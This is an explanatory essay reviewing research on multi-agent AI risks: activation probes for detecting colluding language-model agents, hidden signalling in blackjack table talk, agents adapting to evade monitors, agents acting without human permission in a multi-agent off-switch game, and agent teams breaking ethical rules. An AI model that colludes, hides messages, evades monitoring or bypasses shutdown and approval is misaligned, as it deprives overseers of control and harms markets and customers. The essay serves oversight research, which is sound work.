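Colluding agents can send messages that look innocent, but the computations that produce those messages may still differ from those of honest agents. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a "probe", a simple statistical classifier, to recognise activations typical of a colluding agent. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

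The training data came from committees of four agents that voted between two options. In half of the 100 runs, two agents first received a private channel and instructions to steer the vote while hiding their cooperation. The probe learned to give colluding agents higher scores than honest ones. Rose and colleagues then combined the four scores in several ways to decide whether anyone in the group had colluded.

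Suppose the four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1. One method takes the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 1.8. If the topic of the discussion raised all four scores to about 2, the first method would raise a false alarm and the second would not. But if only one colluder had a high score, the first method might do better. A third method measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

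The researchers tested the probe, without retraining it, on two new kinds of collusion. The first covered six types of task, including sabotage of a code review and manipulation of a share price. In the second, agents played blackjack, and one of them used hidden messages in ordinary table talk to tell another when the remaining cards were favourable. The results below are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

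| Model | Unfamiliar tasks, best method | Unfamiliar tasks, worst method | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The blackjack results are impressive because the collusion was hard to find in the text. Claude models reading the conversations could not identify the colluding games unless they had seen examples of this kind of signalling. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 colluding games when it received examples from the committee votes instead.

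The best figures somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve, though, because no method was best in every case and an auditor has to choose one in advance. In blackjack on GPT-OSS, comparing the upper and lower scores did worse than chance, while measuring the similarity of activations was almost perfect. Rose and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because the ideal test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is, neither of which an auditor knows.

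A high AUROC may also not be enough in practice. On the six unfamiliar tasks, with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion. Suppose a company runs 10,000 committees and ten of them collude. The detector would find about four of the ten and raise about a hundred false alarms. The 1% rate is also uncertain, because there were at most 36 honest runs to test it on.

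Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over many interactions instead. Their method works like the betting of a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the agents are colluding, at odds that would be fair if they were not. If the agents are innocent, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. An auditor who raises the alarm at £100 can therefore check after every round without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Against the exclusive-or rule, a gambler betting at even odds would double the money every round and pass £100 in seven rounds. To keep the overall risk at 1% across all 287 million triples, the target would have to be about £29 billion, which takes 35 rounds. The researchers have not yet tested this method on agents at any scale.

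### Collusion that nobody requested

A more basic limitation is that the colluding agents in the training data had been told to collude. Language models that keep prices high in simulated markets do so without being told to, and their activations may look different.

Rose and colleagues examined this with a set-up from another study, in which two agents reviewed each other's work. A software fault cut their messages short, so neither could check the work properly, but in 229 of 480 rounds agents approved it anyway. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Reading the agents' explanations would hardly have helped, because the agents mentioned coordination in only two of the 229 rounds.

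The 229 rounds may not all have been collusion. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have shown poor judgement instead, in which case a collusion probe should not have flagged them. Until someone separates the collusion from the poor judgement, the experiment can't show how much collusion the probes missed.

The method also performed worse in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents instead of four, the best AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded. Detection at blackjack remained nearly perfect. Nobody knows how the probes would perform on 1,200 agents.

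### Biases that appear only in a population

Some group behaviour involves no secrecy. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that populations of language-model agents with no leader could settle on a shared convention through repeated local interactions. A population could also strongly favour one convention even when its members, tested individually, had no preference. A committed minority could impose a different convention on the rest.

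Unbiased agents can form a biased population if there is a small asymmetry in how they respond to one another. Suppose agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for an object, either A or B. An agent with no experience picks each name half the time, but after a failed match, agents are slightly more willing to switch from B to A than from A to B. If this multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.2 every round, about 97% of the population will use A after twenty rounds. A test of a new agent would miss the asymmetry, because a new agent has no failed matches to respond to.

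Detecting such a bias also requires watching more than one population. A single population could settle on A by luck because it has to settle on something, as a country has to choose which side of the road to drive on. But if 45 of 50 separate populations settle on A, luck is not a plausible explanation. Population experiments can therefore reveal tendencies that are invisible in a single deployment, but only if researchers can repeat the whole process many times.

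Critics of such experiments argued that emergent behaviour in language models is "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models could be reproducing results described in their training data. This is a reasonable concern, because games about conventions have a long research literature. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that populations of models do have properties of their own, but accepts that more work is needed. Researchers could test the objection with unfamiliar games whose outcomes nobody has published. A harmful convention in a deployed population is a problem whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the remedy, because changing how the agents interact will do less if each one has already learned the outcome in training.

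### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Developers want an agent to be corrigible, which includes letting people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed why an agent might allow this voluntarily. Suppose an agent believes that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 if the human always knows whether the action is good, which the agent doesn't, because the human will then permit it only when it is.

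An agent has less reason to wait for a human's approval if the human makes mistakes. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) assumes that the human is more likely to make mistakes when the stakes are small. If an action is worth u, the human approves it with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means a less reliable human. The paper also assumes that the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent then waits only if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. With σ = 2 and β = 1, for example, it waits if it expects the action to be worth 1, but acts without permission if it expects 3.

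Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. A group is corrigible only if two conditions hold. First, all agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent must find waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.

Their formal analysis concerns two agents that choose at the same time. The agents and the human all want the same outcome, but the agents may hold different beliefs about how good each action is, and each knows what the other believes. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, individual corrigibility guarantees group corrigibility, because the first agent faces the same choice as it would alone. The second agent's action adds the same amount whether the first acts or waits.

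The guarantee can fail if the actions interact. Suppose two agents can each repair half of a network. With σ = 2 and β = 1 as before, each expects its own repair to be worth 1, so each would wait if it were alone. But repairing both halves is worth an extra 3. If one agent expects the other to go ahead, its own repair is worth 4 on average, above the threshold of 2, so it is an equilibrium for both to act without permission. Agrawal and colleagues found such failures for several ways of combining the actions, and describe the additive case as a knife-edge.

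An earlier version of the paper illustrates the problem with two countries whose AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Unlike in the formal model, the countries are rivals. These are the payoffs to one system, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed:

| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
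| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system prefers to wait if the other is off or waiting, but prefers to act if the other acts. With the numbers Agrawal and colleagues chose for illustration, a system does better by acting only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act. By their definition, the pair is incorrigible because a bad equilibrium exists, in which both act, but the systems won't necessarily end up in it. Assurances that the other side will wait could be enough to prevent it.

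The result also depends on human error. In the formal model, an agent could never lose by waiting if the human always chose the best available outcome, however the actions combined. More reliable oversight would therefore help groups as well as individuals. The paper contains no experiments with language models, which may not calculate their interests in this way. But it shows that an agent that passes a shutdown test on its own may still fail in a group, so developers should repeat the test while other agents are acting.

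### Organisations that behave worse than their members

Experiments have found a similar gap in ordinary business tasks. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks. Some groups worked as a consultancy proposing solutions to business problems, and others as a software team building products. The groups achieved more of the business goals than single agents did, but complied less well with the ethical rules the models were trained to follow.

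Shen and colleagues still found the gap when they excluded refusals. Refusals could otherwise have explained both findings, because single agents might refuse more often, and an agent that refuses an unethical task scores well on ethics and badly on results. They also had people rate a sample of the work without knowing which kind of system had produced it, and these ratings showed the same difference.

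The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that agents given a small part of a task concentrated on that part and overlooked the ethical limits on the whole. For example, a consultancy's client might want more revenue from its existing customers. One agent identifies the customers who rarely compare prices, a second calculates how much more they would pay, and a third writes a polite letter announcing the increase. None of them may notice that most of these customers are elderly people who find it hard to switch supplier. A single agent doing all three jobs would be more likely to notice. The second apparent cause is that agents that did notice a problem failed to correct the others.

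Monitoring each agent separately can miss a harmful task that the agents have divided among themselves. In the consultancy, however, nothing is hidden, and someone who read the final proposal with all the rules in mind could object to it, so this kind of failure should be easier to catch than secret signalling. Researchers could easily test whether dividing the task is the cause by giving every agent the whole brief and all the ethical rules, then measuring how much of the gap remains.

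### Coordination, shared models and shared news

A statistical link between agents isn't enough to establish its cause. Suppose two tomato buyers never observe each other but read the same harvest report. Each lowers its offer on 90% of the days when the report is good and on 10% of the other days. If half the reports are good, the buyers make the same choice on 82% of days. An auditor who looks separately at the days with good and bad reports will find that the buyers' choices are independent within each group. But an auditor can make this correction only for news it knows about.

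A shared model causes the same difficulty, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices even without contact. Shuffled data show how a group would look if its members were unrelated, so a test that uses them as a baseline could repeatedly flag these copies as coordinating when they are not. A fairer baseline would give the same agents the same information while blocking every channel between them. Population measures such as those in SWARM also need a baseline, because some level of harm may be normal in a given market.

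An investigator can learn more by intervening, for example by giving one agent a false harvest report and seeing whether the other agents' offers change. Rose and colleagues' ideal definition of collusion similarly requires that the agents would have behaved differently without the communication. They used a weaker definition in practice because an investigator usually can't rerun events with a message removed. A company can run such experiments on its own agents in a test environment, but not easily in a live market, where false reports would cost real buyers money.

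### Detectors across companies, and agents that evade them

Probes require access to a model's activations. A company that runs open models on its own machines has that access, and the developer of a closed model can monitor its own customers' agents. In the tomato market, the five chains might use models from four developers, and nobody would have access to the activations of all four. Rose and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each model, so activations from different models can't simply be compared. Using a mix of models therefore makes this kind of monitoring harder, although it also reduces the chance of correlated failures.

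Each developer could instead calculate a suspicion score for its own customers' agents and send only the score to the marketplace. The marketplace would then have to trust the developers and would need a way to make their scores comparable. It also could not use the methods that compare activations directly, which worked best on GPT-OSS.

Agents may adapt to whatever method an auditor uses. A group that knew the auditor checked only pairs, for example, might adopt the exclusive-or rule. Rose and colleagues cite a later study of agents that knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked colluding agents above honest ones fairly well, but the share they caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. An auditor who calibrated the threshold on unsuspecting agents would then unknowingly miss many colluding agents that knew about the monitoring.

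Since some collusion may be impossible to detect, Rose and colleagues recommend designing systems so that it stays detectable. One way is to limit which agents can communicate with each other. If an operator divides 1,200 agents into 120 isolated groups of ten, the number of triples that can communicate falls from 287 million to 14,400, and the number of pairs from 719,400 to 5,400. The same test would then flag about five innocent pairs instead of 719. This works only if the groups stay isolated, and OpenAI tried to isolate its agents but did not fully succeed.

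### Testing groups before release

Shen and colleagues observe that most safety research considers only individual models. System cards, in which developers report their safety tests of a new model, mostly seem to do the same. Reid and colleagues say the controls in their framework depend on methods that are missing, including multi-agent evaluation.

A developer could test a few standard groups. It could give the same tasks to one agent and to a team, as Shen and colleagues did, and publish the differences in results and conduct. It could repeat its shutdown tests with other agents present, including some that go ahead without permission. It could also start many separate populations of the new model and report which conventions they settle on. Companies that combine models from several developers would still have to test their own combinations, because no one developer's system card could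 cover them.
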